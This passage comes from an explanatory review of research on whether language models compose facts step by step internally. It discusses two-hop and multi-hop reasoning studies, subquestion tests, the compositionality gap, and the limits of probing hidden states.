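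A "direct" result is less certain than a "compositional" one, because the model may represent the director in a form that the logit lens can't read. Khandelwal and Pavlick got similar results with a second decoding method and with interventions, so a failure to read the representation is less likely to be the general explanation. But they acknowledge that current methods can decode only some of what a model represents, and that the model may solve some of the arithmetic tasks with algorithms they didn't consider.

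### Why a model can know both facts and not combine them

Earlier two-hop studies had mostly found signs of steps. In 2024, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues found that models often recalled the bridge entity internally, but they found weaker evidence that the models then used it for the second hop. Larger models improved on the first hop but not on the second.

The same year, *Hopping Too Late*, by Biran and colleagues, found that the bridge entity appears in early layers and the second hop takes place in later ones, according to the summary in *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026). This could explain some failures. If a model identifies Texas only in its later layers, it may already have passed the layers that could have supplied the capital. Biran and colleagues tested this by "back-patching", copying a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier one and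 letting the model continue from there. This corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers. Back-patching also gives the model a second run through some of its layers, so the corrected answers come from a computation that the unaided model did not perform.

A correct answer in such studies may come from memory. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model has surely seen her name near the answer, "United States", many times. They therefore excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training.

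*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* trained Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, so the models could not have memorised the combinations. Without writing out steps, they could combine an invented fact with a real one, but not two invented facts. They did well on the same kind of question when they could write out the steps, so they had learned the facts. Success in this setup is strong evidence of an internal two-step computation, but failure is harder to interpret, because models may be less able to use facts learned from a little extra training than facts they met throughout their original training.

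In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a detailed account of such a failure in a much simpler network. They trained an eight-layer transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, from scratch on facts about meaningless symbols. The training data included every fact on its own, but only some also appeared in two-hop examples.

At first the network answered its two-hop training questions almost perfectly but did badly on new combinations of facts, which suggests that it had memorised the answers. After much more training, it could also answer new combinations of facts that had appeared in other two-hop examples. Because it answered the training questions correctly both before and after this change, looking only at those answers would not have revealed it.

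To see what had changed inside the network, Zhang and colleagues took its representation of a bridge entity from one fact and inserted it into a two-hop question with the same bridge entity. In the Dallas question, this would be like replacing the representation of "Texas" with one taken from a sentence about Houston. Early in training, the substitution usually made the answer wrong, but this happened less often as the network got better at new combinations. The network therefore seems to have developed a common representation of each entity that it could reuse.

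Accuracy stayed near chance, however long training continued, on questions whose second fact had never been the second step of a training example. The network identified the bridge entity but then failed to continue. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how the network answers questions about a single fact. Its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers only convert it into output, so the upper layers are never trained to look up that fact from a bridge entity. When Zhang and colleagues changed the design so that the hidden states went through the same layers twice, the network learned to answer these questions as well.

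Real language models are far larger and their training data far messier, so the same explanation may not hold for them. But the result does show that a network can process two questions with the same structure differently because of how the facts appeared in training, a difference that can't be detected from the questions alone.

### Longer chains

If a model works through a four-hop question one fact at a time, as the human decomposition does, the first bridge entity should appear in earlier layers than the final answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Layer-Order Inversion* with two fairly small open models, GPT-J 6B and Llama 3 8B. They copied hidden states into a separate prompt, had the model describe what each one contained, and recorded the earliest layer at which each entity appeared.

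For two-hop questions, the bridge entity appeared before the answer, as expected. In Llama 3, it first appeared at layer 4.6 on average, at the words naming the question's subject, and the answer appeared at layer 10.1, at the end of the question. For four-hop questions, the final answer appeared at layer 4.2, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. The model answered these questions and each of their individual facts correctly.

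Liu and colleagues propose that a model first recalls many associated facts at once, including some from late in the chain, and then selects among them in its deeper layers. On this view, the answer that appears early is only tentative. They also cite earlier work in which models could still answer some multi-hop questions after researchers removed the fact needed for the first hop. Decoding from early layers is noisy, though the inversion in four-hop questions remained after Liu and colleagues filtered out doubtful cases. More fundamentally, the layer where an entity becomes readable may not be the layer where the model uses it. A model might form a tentative answer early and still use the bridge entities to reach its final one.

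Chains of arithmetic look more orderly. Brauer and colleagues gave DeepSeek V3, a large open model, small systems of equations. In one, ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, and the question is the value of 3da − 79. A person would go through these values:

51 → 102 → 81 → 243 → 164

When the model wrote out no work, values of this kind appeared in the same order across its layers, averaged over 500 problems. The early values appeared in shallower layers and the answer in the deepest, all at the single position in the text where the model was about to answer. The human sequence seems to describe the model's usual procedure on this task fairly well. However, DeepSeek V3 solved only 31% of these problems without writing, so a model may use the right steps but carry them out badly.

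A model can recall both facts needed for a sum and still fail to add them. Brauer and colleagues asked a model for sums of two facts, such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon, and added a row of meaningless dots before the answer. With the dots, accuracy rose from 21% to 24%, and both atomic numbers became readable at the dots. When the model answered correctly, the sum was also readable just before the answer. The sum was missing when the model answered wrongly, although both numbers were still there.

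### How far current models get without writing

Open models still have trouble when they must recall the facts from memory. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) built questions from chains of facts in Wikidata, a public database, and removed chains with obvious shortcuts. It tested models with reasoning switched off and counted only questions for which a model knew every fact. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models correctly answered 37% to 64% of two-hop questions and at most 12% of those with four or more hops.

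The same models did much better when the prompt contained the facts. Detkov and colleagues gave every entity an invented name, so that the models could not rely on memory, and mixed in 16 irrelevant chains. All three models then answered every two-hop question correctly, and at least 94% of three-hop ones. They therefore have more trouble following a chain through their own memory than following one in the prompt. But putting the facts in the prompt replaces recall with search, so a good score there is weak evidence of how a model handles the original question.

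The best proprietary models have improved quickly. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, wrote questions designed to prevent lucky guesses and memorised combinations, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. GPT-4, from 2023, answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop ones. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% and 34% when the prompt also contained the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler, and 46% and 18% without them. The filler therefore helped considerably, despite containing no information about the problem. Google's service didn't allow Greenblatt to turn off Gemini's reasoning, and the workaround leaves a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned in hidden text.

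Greenblatt left out questions such as "On what day of the month was the 17th US president born?" People would count two hops, first to Andrew Johnson and then to his birthday. But "17th US president" is such a common way to refer to Johnson that a model may treat it almost as another name for him. A model may therefore need fewer hops than the human decomposition contains.

In September 2026, Subramani compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 prompts. Both models had to answer immediately, and OpenAI's system reported no hidden reasoning tokens in any of either model's 540 responses. Four of the prompts form a series. To answer the shortest, a model has to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname and name the element with that atomic number. The others replace "Belgrade" with longer and longer descriptions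 of the city.

| How the question identifies Belgrade | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Astra's accuracy fell each time the question replaced a name with a description. This pattern would be expected if the model had to work out each name before continuing, and it is hard to explain by a memorised answer to the whole question. But a long, convoluted sentence may be harder to process however the model answers it, and each figure rests on only 20 to 50 attempts. Subramani thinks it unlikely that Astra skipped steps on most of the prompts, but that it may have skipped some.

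Astra can also follow chains of lookups in the prompt without writing out steps. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on 1,000 such questions with up to ten hops, against 63% for GPT-5.5. Its ability to work without writing is uneven, though, as it solved only 31% of sudoku puzzles under the same conditions.

Nobody outside OpenAI can say with confidence what produced the improvement. Subramani takes Astra to be a looped transformer, which runs its hidden states through the same layers more than once before it produces a token, and suggests that looping especially helps unwritten step-by-step reasoning. That would fit the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, where looping let a small network complete a second hop that it otherwise couldn't. However, the machine learning author Sebastian Raschka treated reports about Astra's architecture as rumours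 in an article from the same month. These results for Astra and Gemini are all accuracy scores. Outside researchers cannot trace features in either model as Lindsey and colleagues did in Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the models that are best at unwritten multi-step reasoning are among those whose internal steps we know least about.

### When two routes lead to the same answer

There is no general figure for how often a human decomposition matches a model's unaided computation, and I doubt one would mean much. The evidence for a match is good for the antonym task, the chained equations and at least part of the Dallas question, but poor for directors' birth years and for carrying in addition. Neither subject matter nor difficulty separates these cases neatly, since arithmetic and factual recall each appear on both sides. A model's training history seems to matter more, in particular whether it has learned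 the whole mapping as one operation and whether it has ever had to use the second fact as a second step.

A model may use more than one route even on a single question. Lindsey and colleagues found both a clear Texas step and a shortcut on the same prompt. Khandelwal and Pavlick's method would presumably count such a prompt as compositional if Texas ranked highly, because the score measures only the intermediate value.

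An invented example shows why this matters for interventions. Suppose each route adds points to an answer, and the model outputs the answer with the most points. The route through Texas adds 3 points to Austin and the shortcut adds 2. If a researcher swaps Texas for California, Sacramento gets 3 points and Austin keeps 2, so the model outputs "Sacramento" and appears to rely on the state. If the route through Texas instead adds 2 points and the shortcut adds 3, the model still outputs "Austin" after the same swap, and the state appears irrelevant even though it supplied two-fifths of the original support. If the researcher removes either route without replacing it, the answer remains Austin with either set of points, so neither route appears to matter.

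Measuring how much altering one route changes the probability of the answer, and for what share of questions, is more informative. The strength of the alteration also matters, because a strong enough one may reveal a route that contributes little under ordinary conditions. Lindsey and colleagues had to inject replacement features more strongly in some of their other swaps, where the features did not represent a U.S. state.

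A mixture of routes is more awkward for an engineer who edits a model's facts than either route alone. After the edit that moves Dallas to Oklahoma, the two routes support different capitals, and which one the model names could depend on small differences in the question's wording.

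## Does answering the subquestions show that the model used them?

Researchers can test even a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra on subquestions, because they need only its answers. A model can answer the full question correctly but get a subquestion wrong, or answer every subquestion correctly but still get the full question wrong. Researchers have drawn conclusions about models' reasoning from both results.

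### Where the subquestions come from

Subquestion datasets can be built by splitting existing questions, as Tang and colleagues did with 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, but the resulting subquestions contain only words from the original. Malon and Bai (2020), in *Generating Followup Questions for Interpretable Multi-hop Question Answering*, instead trained a network to read the first paragraph and generate a follow-up question. One original question asks for the birth year of an actress described only as the then wife of the co-creator of *The Nanny*. The network generated "what year was fran drescher born in?", which is what a person would ask next. But when the original question asked what year a civil war ended, the network generated "what was the name of the russian civil war?", which already names the war.

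Malon and Bai gave both versions, along with the paragraph containing the answer, to a separate system they trained only on one-step questions. It gave exactly the right answer to 27.6% of the original questions and 14.7% of the follow-ups. The follow-ups should have been easier, so their wording was evidently a problem. Malon and Bai also concluded that many of the original questions needed only one step.

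Newer datasets often start from the subquestions. In *Omanic*, Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026) joined single-step questions into four-step ones, so the subquestions fit the full questions exactly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote much of the text, and ten annotators spent about 300 hours checking the test set. In one example, the subquestions are who wrote *Candida* (Bernard Shaw), what country Shaw was a citizen of (Ireland), how many three-member committees seven people can form (35), and which Irish party was founded 35 years before 1968 (Fine Gael).

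### Right answers with a failed part

Tang and colleagues tested DFGN, DecompRC and CogQA, three of the best HotpotQA systems of the time. All three were small, specialised networks, so the results describe an older kind of system. Each question came with ten paragraphs, two relevant and eight distractors. The table gives DFGN's results as percentages of the 1,000 items, counting only exact matches with the reference answer as correct.

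| First subquestion | Second subquestion | Whole question right | Whole question wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 23.0 | 4.9 |
| Right | Wrong | 9.7 | 17.0 |
| Wrong | Right | 17.9 | 3.5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 7.5 | 16.5 |
| Total | | 58.1 | 41.9 |

DFGN answered 58.1% of the whole questions correctly, but only 23.0 of those points come from items where it also got both subquestions right. The share of its correct answers that came with at least one failed part is therefore:

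(58.1 − 23.0) / 58.1 = 35.1 / 58.1 = 60.4%

The figure was 50.4% for DecompRC and 49.8% for CogQA. This is partly due to strict marking, under which "1986 to 2013" was wrong if the reference answer was "from 1986 to 2013". When Tang and colleagues also accepted near matches, the rates fell to between 38% and 49%.

In the Guns N' Roses example, the correct answer is 1999 and the film is *End of Days*. Tang and colleagues show a system that answered 1999 but named the film as *True Lies*, another Schwarzenegger film described in one of the distractors. *True Lies* came out in 1994, so the system probably didn't get 1999 from it. They think it just found the year near the words "Guns N' Roses", which they call local pattern matching. They say the second subquestion closely resembled the text around the answer in many of the failures, but they don't report how many, or whether the resemblance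 was weaker when a system got everything right.

Their table contains better evidence for this diagnosis, which they do not discuss. DFGN answered 60% of whole questions correctly when it got the first subquestion right and 56% when it got it wrong, so being able to name the film made almost no difference. For the second subquestion, the figures were 83% and 34%. In the other two systems, the first subquestion made a difference of at most 6 points and the second about 60. Some of the second subquestion's effect is automatic, because it has the same answer as the whole question. With the looser marking, the first subquestion makes a slightly larger difference, of 6 to 11 points, but that is still small for a step on which the answer supposedly depends.

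### Questions that need only one step

Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, had already found that much of HotpotQA can be answered in one step. For example, one question asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala protects. The reader is meant to find that the reserve protects bonobos, and then that bonobos used to be called pygmy chimpanzees. But only one of the ten paragraphs provided is about an animal, so the reader can answer from that paragraph and ignore the reserve.

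Min and colleagues built a system that read each paragraph separately, so it could not combine two of them. It scored 67 on F1, which measures from 0 to 100 how much the words of an answer overlap with the correct one. The best system at the time scored just under 70. They also tested people on a sample of 200 questions. Those who saw everything scored 87, and those who saw only one of the two relevant paragraphs scored 82. They then sorted 100 questions by hand and judged that only 27 needed two steps. In 35, the distractors were too weak to hide the answer, as with the bonobo, and 26 contained more description than was needed to find the answer.

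Replacing the distractors with more misleading ones cut the one-paragraph system's score from 67 to 47. Retraining the system on the new kind of distractor brought the score back up to 60.

Tang and colleagues' annotators removed questions that didn't need two steps, but they judged this from the two relevant paragraphs alone, so they couldn't have noticed that none of the other eight paragraphs was about an animal. Shortcuts like this probably remained in the 1,000 items, which would help explain why the first subquestion mattered so little.

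### What a failed part leaves open

A system that cannot name the film may still have used it to answer the original question, because the subquestion may require a different ability. There are signs in the same data that it often does.

On 17.2% of the items, DFGN answered the whole question but failed the second subquestion. That subquestion has the same answer as the whole question and already names the film. A system that only matches the words "Guns N' Roses" should find 1999 just as easily from it, so skipping the first step can't explain these failures. Unfamiliar wording might explain them, since the systems were designed for long, complicated questions and the subquestions are short.

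According to Malon and Bai, DecompRC divides a question into two subquestions, inserts the first answer into the second subquestion and then answers it. Tang and colleagues used its dividing component to build their dataset. Yet DecompRC also failed a subquestion for half of the full questions it answered correctly. It may have answered some of those without dividing them, but a system built around a step can evidently still fail when asked about that step directly.

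*Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* examined such failures more closely in a modern model, Google's Gemma 3 27B. The researchers translated Tang and colleagues' dataset and a second one into French, Russian, Arabic and Chinese. First, they removed every question that the tested models could answer with one of its documents missing, which rules out most of the shortcuts that Min and colleagues found. With everything in English, Gemma failed a subquestion for about 12% of the whole questions it answered correctly. When at least one document was in a different language from the question, it failed the first subquestion alone for up to 33%, with the highest rate for questions in Chinese.

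The researchers call these cases "unfaithful", although Gemma had not stated any reasoning to be faithful or unfaithful. They then deleted words from each document and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. When Gemma had failed the first subquestion, the document with the bridge entity still accounted for at least a third of the two documents' combined effect. In most of these settings, its share was larger than when Gemma had answered everything correctly. Adding documents on similar topics also hurt Gemma's answers more than adding unrelated ones.

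So Gemma used the first document even when it could not name the bridge entity on request, which means the failed subquestion doesn't show that the model ignored the information. Gemma may have identified the entity internally, or used the document in a way that doesn't correspond to either subquestion.

### The compositionality gap

DFGN also failed in the opposite way. On 4.9% of the items it answered both subquestions correctly and got the whole question wrong. In 2022, Press and colleagues gave this kind of failure a name, the compositionality gap, which later work usually calculates as a share of the questions whose parts a model can answer:

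gap = (all parts right, whole wrong) / (all parts right)

For DFGN that is 4.9 / (23.0 + 4.9), or 17.6%. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* instead divides by the number of whole questions the model got wrong, which for DFGN would give 4.9 / 41.9, or 11.7%. Figures from different papers can therefore look comparable when they aren't.

*Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (Plaat, Wong and colleagues, 2024) reports that Press and colleagues found the gap did not shrink in larger versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. The larger versions recalled more single facts, but their ability to combine them improved more slowly.

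The gap has since narrowed in some models without disappearing. Khandelwal and Pavlick found in 2025 that, on four tasks with 100 examples each, the gap fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% in the largest. It was 49% for GPT-4o and 41% for DeepSeek-V3. It was smaller for two reasoning models of the same generation, at 18% for o4-mini and 31% for DeepSeek-R1, which could both write up to 2,000 tokens before answering. The prompts did not name the relations, so the models may have failed on some examples because they did not work out what the task was.

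A single correct answer to a subquestion can also be luck. *Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) asked models with 7 to 13 billion parameters for each historical date in several wordings. Between 15% and 44% of the cases that passed an ordinary subquestion test failed this stricter one, so some apparent failures to combine facts are due to unreliable knowledge of those facts.

Yu and colleagues also asked questions that require comparing two dates, such as whether the telephone or powered flight came first. Among cases where a model had passed both tests, Qwen3-8B never failed the comparison, Qwen2.5-7B failed 12% of the time and DeepHermes-3 failed 47%, although the three knew the dates about equally well. The samples are tiny, however, and the 47% is 9 questions out of 19. The researchers also reviewed 251 failures across all their tests and attributed 28% to scoring or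 formatting.

Gu and colleagues tested stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on the harder questions in *Omanic*. When a model had answered all four parts of a question correctly, it got the whole question right only about 60% of the time if it had to answer directly. The whole question was multiple choice, and guessing would give 25%. Prompting for a chain of thought added 21.9 percentage points, but it added nothing when the model had failed three of the four parts. This makes sense if the written steps help the model combine facts but cannot supply missing ones.

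The size of the gap also depends on how the parts fit together. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt found that models were somewhat better at adding up several separate facts than at following a chain of the same number of facts, where each is needed to find the next. The gap depends on training too. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) describes a model that could name a person's friend and give that friend's birthday. For a held-out group of people, though, it almost always failed when asked for "the birthday of X's friend".

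Wrong answers can suggest which step failed. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that three small models correctly answered at least 19 of 20 single-step questions for each hop, but only 11 or 12 of the 20 combined questions. Their wrong answers were typically the bridge entity, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. The models may have completed the first step and stopped there. But a model might also say "Denmark" because the word often appears near "Hamlet", without having taken any step.

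### A prompt that does the combining

Along with their measure, Press and colleagues proposed a remedy called self-ask, in which the prompt leads the model to write a follow-up question, answer it, and repeat until it can answer the original. For the Dallas question, the model might first write the question of which state Dallas is in. A search engine can answer the follow-ups instead of the model. According to Plaat and colleagues, self-ask scored a few percentage points higher than ordinary chain-of-thought prompting on three sets of multi-hop questions. People impose relatively little structure with self-ask, because they require follow-up questions but don't choose them.

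*Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* imposes the whole decomposition. Of the questions Gemma got wrong, up to 18% were ones where it had answered both subquestions correctly. (That maximum comes from tests entirely in Chinese, and with mixed languages the figure was at most 11%.) Telling Gemma to think step by step only partly helped. The researchers then used a prompt with three stages:

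1. Ask the first subquestion.
2. Insert Gemma's answer into the second subquestion and ask that.
3. Show Gemma both subquestions with its answers, and ask the original question.

On the questions where Gemma had known both parts but failed the whole, this raised its average F1 score from 7 to 40.

The prompt must have helped by combining the two facts rather than supplying them, because Gemma could already answer both subquestions. People had decided where to divide the question and which part came first, and the prompting procedure carried the first answer into the second part. By the third stage, the prompt already contained the answer to the whole question, which is the same as the answer to the second subquestion, so Gemma only had to repeat it. The improvement is good evidence that the unaided run had failed to combine the two facts, but it doesn't show whether Gemma had retrieved the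 bridge entity and then lost it, or had never begun to retrieve it. The researchers present the prompt as a diagnostic tool rather than a method for everyday use, because it depends on subquestions prepared in advance.

A score of 40 is surprisingly low for a task that amounts to copying. Replacing Gemma's own answers in the prompt with the reference answers made little difference on these questions, so wrong intermediate answers are not the reason. Failure to combine the facts is very unlikely to be the reason either, because the prompt already contains the combined result. Some of the remaining errors are probably in the form of the answer. For instance, Gemma more often replied in the wrong language when a question in Arabic, Chinese or Russian came with documents in other languages. If so, some of the original "compositional failures" were not failures to combine facts, and the prompt's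 success rate understates how well it fixes those that were.

### When every answer is right

On the remaining 23.0% of items, DFGN answered the whole question and both of its parts. Tang and colleagues suggest that subquestion scores could help ensure that models which answer everything correctly "actually go through the reasoning steps as desired". But a system could answer the bonobo question by picking out the only paragraph about an animal, and also say which animal the reserve protects when asked. It would get all three answers right without using the reserve to find the animal's former name. Llama 3 3B may do something similar when it gives directors' birth years with no readable trace of the director.

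Matching errors would be better evidence that a system uses the film to reach its answer. For example, it might wrongly name *True Lies* and then answer the whole question with a year that fits *True Lies*.

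## Does finding a step's answer inside the model show that the model computed it?

With a probe, researchers can look for a bridge entity while the model works on the original question, which avoids the kind of interference that the extra subquestion caused in the Director Task. But a probe can be accurate even if the model didn't compute the entity, because the probe can learn to output "Texas" from the activations of a model that never worked out the state.

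### The researcher chooses the labels

To build a probe for the Dallas question, a researcher runs a model on many questions about the capital of the state containing some city, and saves the hidden state at a chosen layer and token each time. The researcher labels each hidden state with the right answer to the first step, such as Texas for Dallas or California for Oakland, and trains the probe to predict the label from the hidden state. The most common kind, a linear probe, scores each possible label with a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state plus a constant, and outputs the label with the highest score. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on examples left out of training.

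Researchers choose the decomposition when they choose a probe's labels, because they have to decide that the U.S. state is a step before they can train a probe for it. A probe with fifty state names as labels will output one of them whatever the model is doing. A probe for the city's county or its first letter might also score well, though nobody would call either a step towards "Austin".

A probe's labels can come from the model's behaviour instead of a decomposition. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) copied individual hidden states from chains of thought into runs where the model had to answer the same question directly. They labelled each state by whether the direct run then gave the right answer. On unseen questions, their probes could usually tell the two kinds of state apart. Because these labels don't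 assume particular steps, they also don't show which intermediate values a state contains.

### When the probe learns the task itself

Suppose a hidden state represents "Dallas" and nothing about Texas. A flexible enough probe, trained on enough cities, could learn which U.S. state each city is in and output "Texas" anyway. The link from Dallas to Texas would then come from the probe, not from the model's computation. Hewitt and Liang (2019) make the general point in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a hidden state preserves everything about the input, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough training data can learn any task from it.

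They proposed to measure this with control tasks. Their probes predicted parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the hidden states of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 labels at random and kept that label wherever the word appeared. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

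selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with an additional layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe's accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because it did almost as well on the random labels. When Hewitt and Liang cut the additional layer to 10 units, selectivity rose to 16.6 and accuracy on parts of speech hardly changed.

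Selectivity is a rough measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task, which uses random labels, doesn't resemble a natural language task, and that a lookup table with no trained parameters could solve it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the researchers probed a model with random weights, so that accuracy depends on the hidden states as well as on the probe.

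Another safeguard is to test the probe on items that were not in its training data. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, used different words for training and testing, so memorising each word's count would not help. For the Dallas question, the researcher would test the probe on cities left out of its training. Little in the name "Lubbock" indicates that the city is in Texas, so a probe that gets it right probably used information in the hidden state.

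### Information that the task doesn't need

Even if the information comes from the model, the model may not be using it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version every training sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help the networks decide. They then probed the networks for the tense of new sentences. In one network the probe was 82.8% accurate, almost the same as the 82.9% it reached when training had included other tenses. Guessing would be 50% accurate.

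Much of this information came from the networks' initial word representations, which were pretrained on other text. In a related test, the probe's accuracy fell from 82% to 61% when the same kind of network started from random word representations. Modern language models learn from far more text and aren't trained for a single task, so they have even more opportunity to represent things that a particular question doesn't require.

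Presence, computation and use are separate claims about an intermediate value. The value is *present* if someone can recover it from the hidden state. The model has *computed* it if the model itself, rather than the probe, worked it out from other information. The model has *used* it if the answer depends on it. High probe accuracy is evidence of presence, but testing for use requires an intervention. *Amnesic Probing* (2020), an early example, removes a property such as part of speech from a hidden state to see whether the model's predictions change.

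### Sub-answers before and during a chain of thought

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, used probes to find out when a model works out the intermediate values of an arithmetic problem. A typical problem was:

A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?

Three worked examples in the prompt showed the models how to lay out their chain of thought. The models had to restate the equations, write B = 5, substitute that into the first equation and write A = 6. They followed this layout almost perfectly. The prompt therefore imposed this sequence, and the results describe how the models compute when they follow those steps.

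Kudo and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each variable at every layer and token position, using 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 for testing. They counted a value as computed at the first position where a probe's accuracy passed 90%. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the best probe before the chain of thought began predicted the sub-answer, B, correctly in 51% of problems and the answer, A, in 18%. Within the chain, accuracy was 95% to 100% for the values needed to reach the answer. The other eight models tested showed the same pattern. Kudo and colleagues concluded that models compute sub-answers while writing the chain, and that the chain therefore faithfully reflects the computation.

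They also replaced hidden states with those from other problems. Replacing states in the chain often changed the final answer, while replacing those in the problem statement had little effect. This supports their view that the answer depends on the chain. But they kept the written chain fixed up to the point they were testing, so the model could still read the numbers in the chain even when they altered the problem statement's hidden states.

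The 18% for A is probably no better than guessing. Five of the nine models gave exactly 17.8%, which is presumably what a probe scores by always choosing the most common answer. The 51% for B is harder to interpret. When the problems included an irrelevant equation, such as C = 4 + 5, then before the chain the best probe read B, which was needed for the answer, in 48% of problems and C, which was not, in 44%. The model's need for B seems to have had little to do with why the probe could sometimes read it that early.

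One possibility is that the probe did some of the arithmetic. Kudo and colleagues made sure that no expression such as 2 + 3 appeared in both training and test problems, so the probe couldn't memorise that 2 + 3 = 5. That doesn't prevent it from adding. Suppose the hidden state contains the quantities 2 and 3 but not their sum. A linear probe can give each candidate answer *s* this score:

score(*s*) = 2*s* × 2 + 2*s* × 3 − *s*² = 10*s* − *s*²

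The score is 24 for *s* = 4, 25 for *s* = 5 and 24 for *s* = 6, so the probe outputs 5. The same weights give the correct sum for any other two digits. The real problems mix addition and subtraction, which would make such a probe less accurate, but it could still do better than guessing even if the model had not done any addition.

### A digit that probes miss

Shalev Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, tested probes on a digit copied from the question, which no model has to compute. The study made ten versions of each of 77 word problems, differing only in the last digit of one number. For some problems, it also varied a second number separately, which gave 137 families of ten prompts. Since the prompts in a family are otherwise identical, the changed digit must cause any later difference between their hidden states.

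The hidden states came from the last token of the prompt, where researchers often look for computed values because the answer is about to begin. Shalev Merin subtracted each family's average hidden state from those of its ten members, which removed what the prompts had in common, and trained a probe on the remainder. On unfamiliar questions, this "minimal-pair" probe identified the digit with an average accuracy of 0.79 to 0.88 in three open models and 0.92 to 0.97 in a fourth. A standard probe, which takes one prompt at a time, scored 0.12 to 0.27, and guessing would score 0.10.

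So the digit was present, but the standard probe mostly missed it. Changing one digit alters the hidden state far less than changing the whole question does, and the larger differences obscure the smaller one. Training on about 45,000 questions raised the best standard probe's score to 0.52 in one layer of one model. The minimal-pair probe avoids the problem, but it needs all ten versions of a question. It can therefore show that a digit is present, but it can't read the digit from a single new prompt.

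A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a value is absent. This matters less when prompts are nearly identical. For bare questions such as "What is 247 plus 580?", the standard probe read the last digit of each number with an accuracy of at least 0.96. The problems Kudo and colleagues used also share a fixed format, but when Shalev Merin repeated their set-up, the standard probe read the first digit of B's equation with an accuracy of only 0.59 at the end of the prompt, where the minimal-pairs method read it perfectly. The 90% rule would count that digit as missing at that point, even though it appears in the question.

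Successful probes are ambiguous too. Shalev Merin added a sentence to the word problems saying that a nearby park had 43 benches, and varied either the number or a colour word describing the benches. In one model, the irrelevant number could be recovered from minimal pairs with an accuracy of 0.96 to 1.00, and the colour with at least 0.99. Yet changing the number almost never changed the start of the model's answer. Every word the study varied left a trace where the answer begins, so a probe for B could be combining traces of the 2 and the 3.

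### Five questions about a computed value

Shalev Merin then developed a series of tests to separate copying, mixing and computation. For example, in the problem A = 1 + B, B = 3 + 2, a probe might seem to find B = 5 in the hidden state.

A probe may find the sum 5 in a hidden state that contains only 3 and 2 separately, because the probe can do the addition itself. To measure how well it can do this, the researcher trains the same kind of probe on artificial codes that contain only the separate digits. If the probe does better on the real hidden states, the model has combined the digits in some way, though not necessarily by adding them.

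*Does it follow the operation?* If the problem changes from B = 3 + 2 to B = 3 − 2, a model that computes B should represent 1 instead of 5. A general-purpose mixture of 3 and 2 could make both the sum and the difference readable, whatever the sign. Reading the sum with high accuracy doesn't distinguish these cases, because four arbitrary functions of the two digits were readable with an accuracy of at least 0.99 just before Qwen2.5-7B wrote B.

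Shalev Merin therefore measured how much of the variation between hidden states the sum and the difference each explained, after removing the effects of the copied digits. One set of word problems had answers of the form *a* + *b* − *c*, and a second set changed the first sign to a minus. In Ouro-1.4B, a small looped model, the sum explained 0.006 of the remaining variation in the plus problems and the difference 0.004. In the minus problems the sum explained 0.001 and the difference 0.008. The average advantage of the correct operation was:

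½ × [(0.006 − 0.004) + (0.008 − 0.001)] = 0.0045

This is a little over 60% of the average share that the correct operation explained (0.007). The signal followed the operation, but the operation explained less than 1% of the variation.

A random mixture of copied digits could favour the correct operation by chance. To test this, Shalev Merin generated 420 artificial sets of hidden states that contained copied digits and random mixtures of them, but no computed value. The largest ratio in any of these sets was 0.19, while Ouro passed the study's threshold of 0.30.

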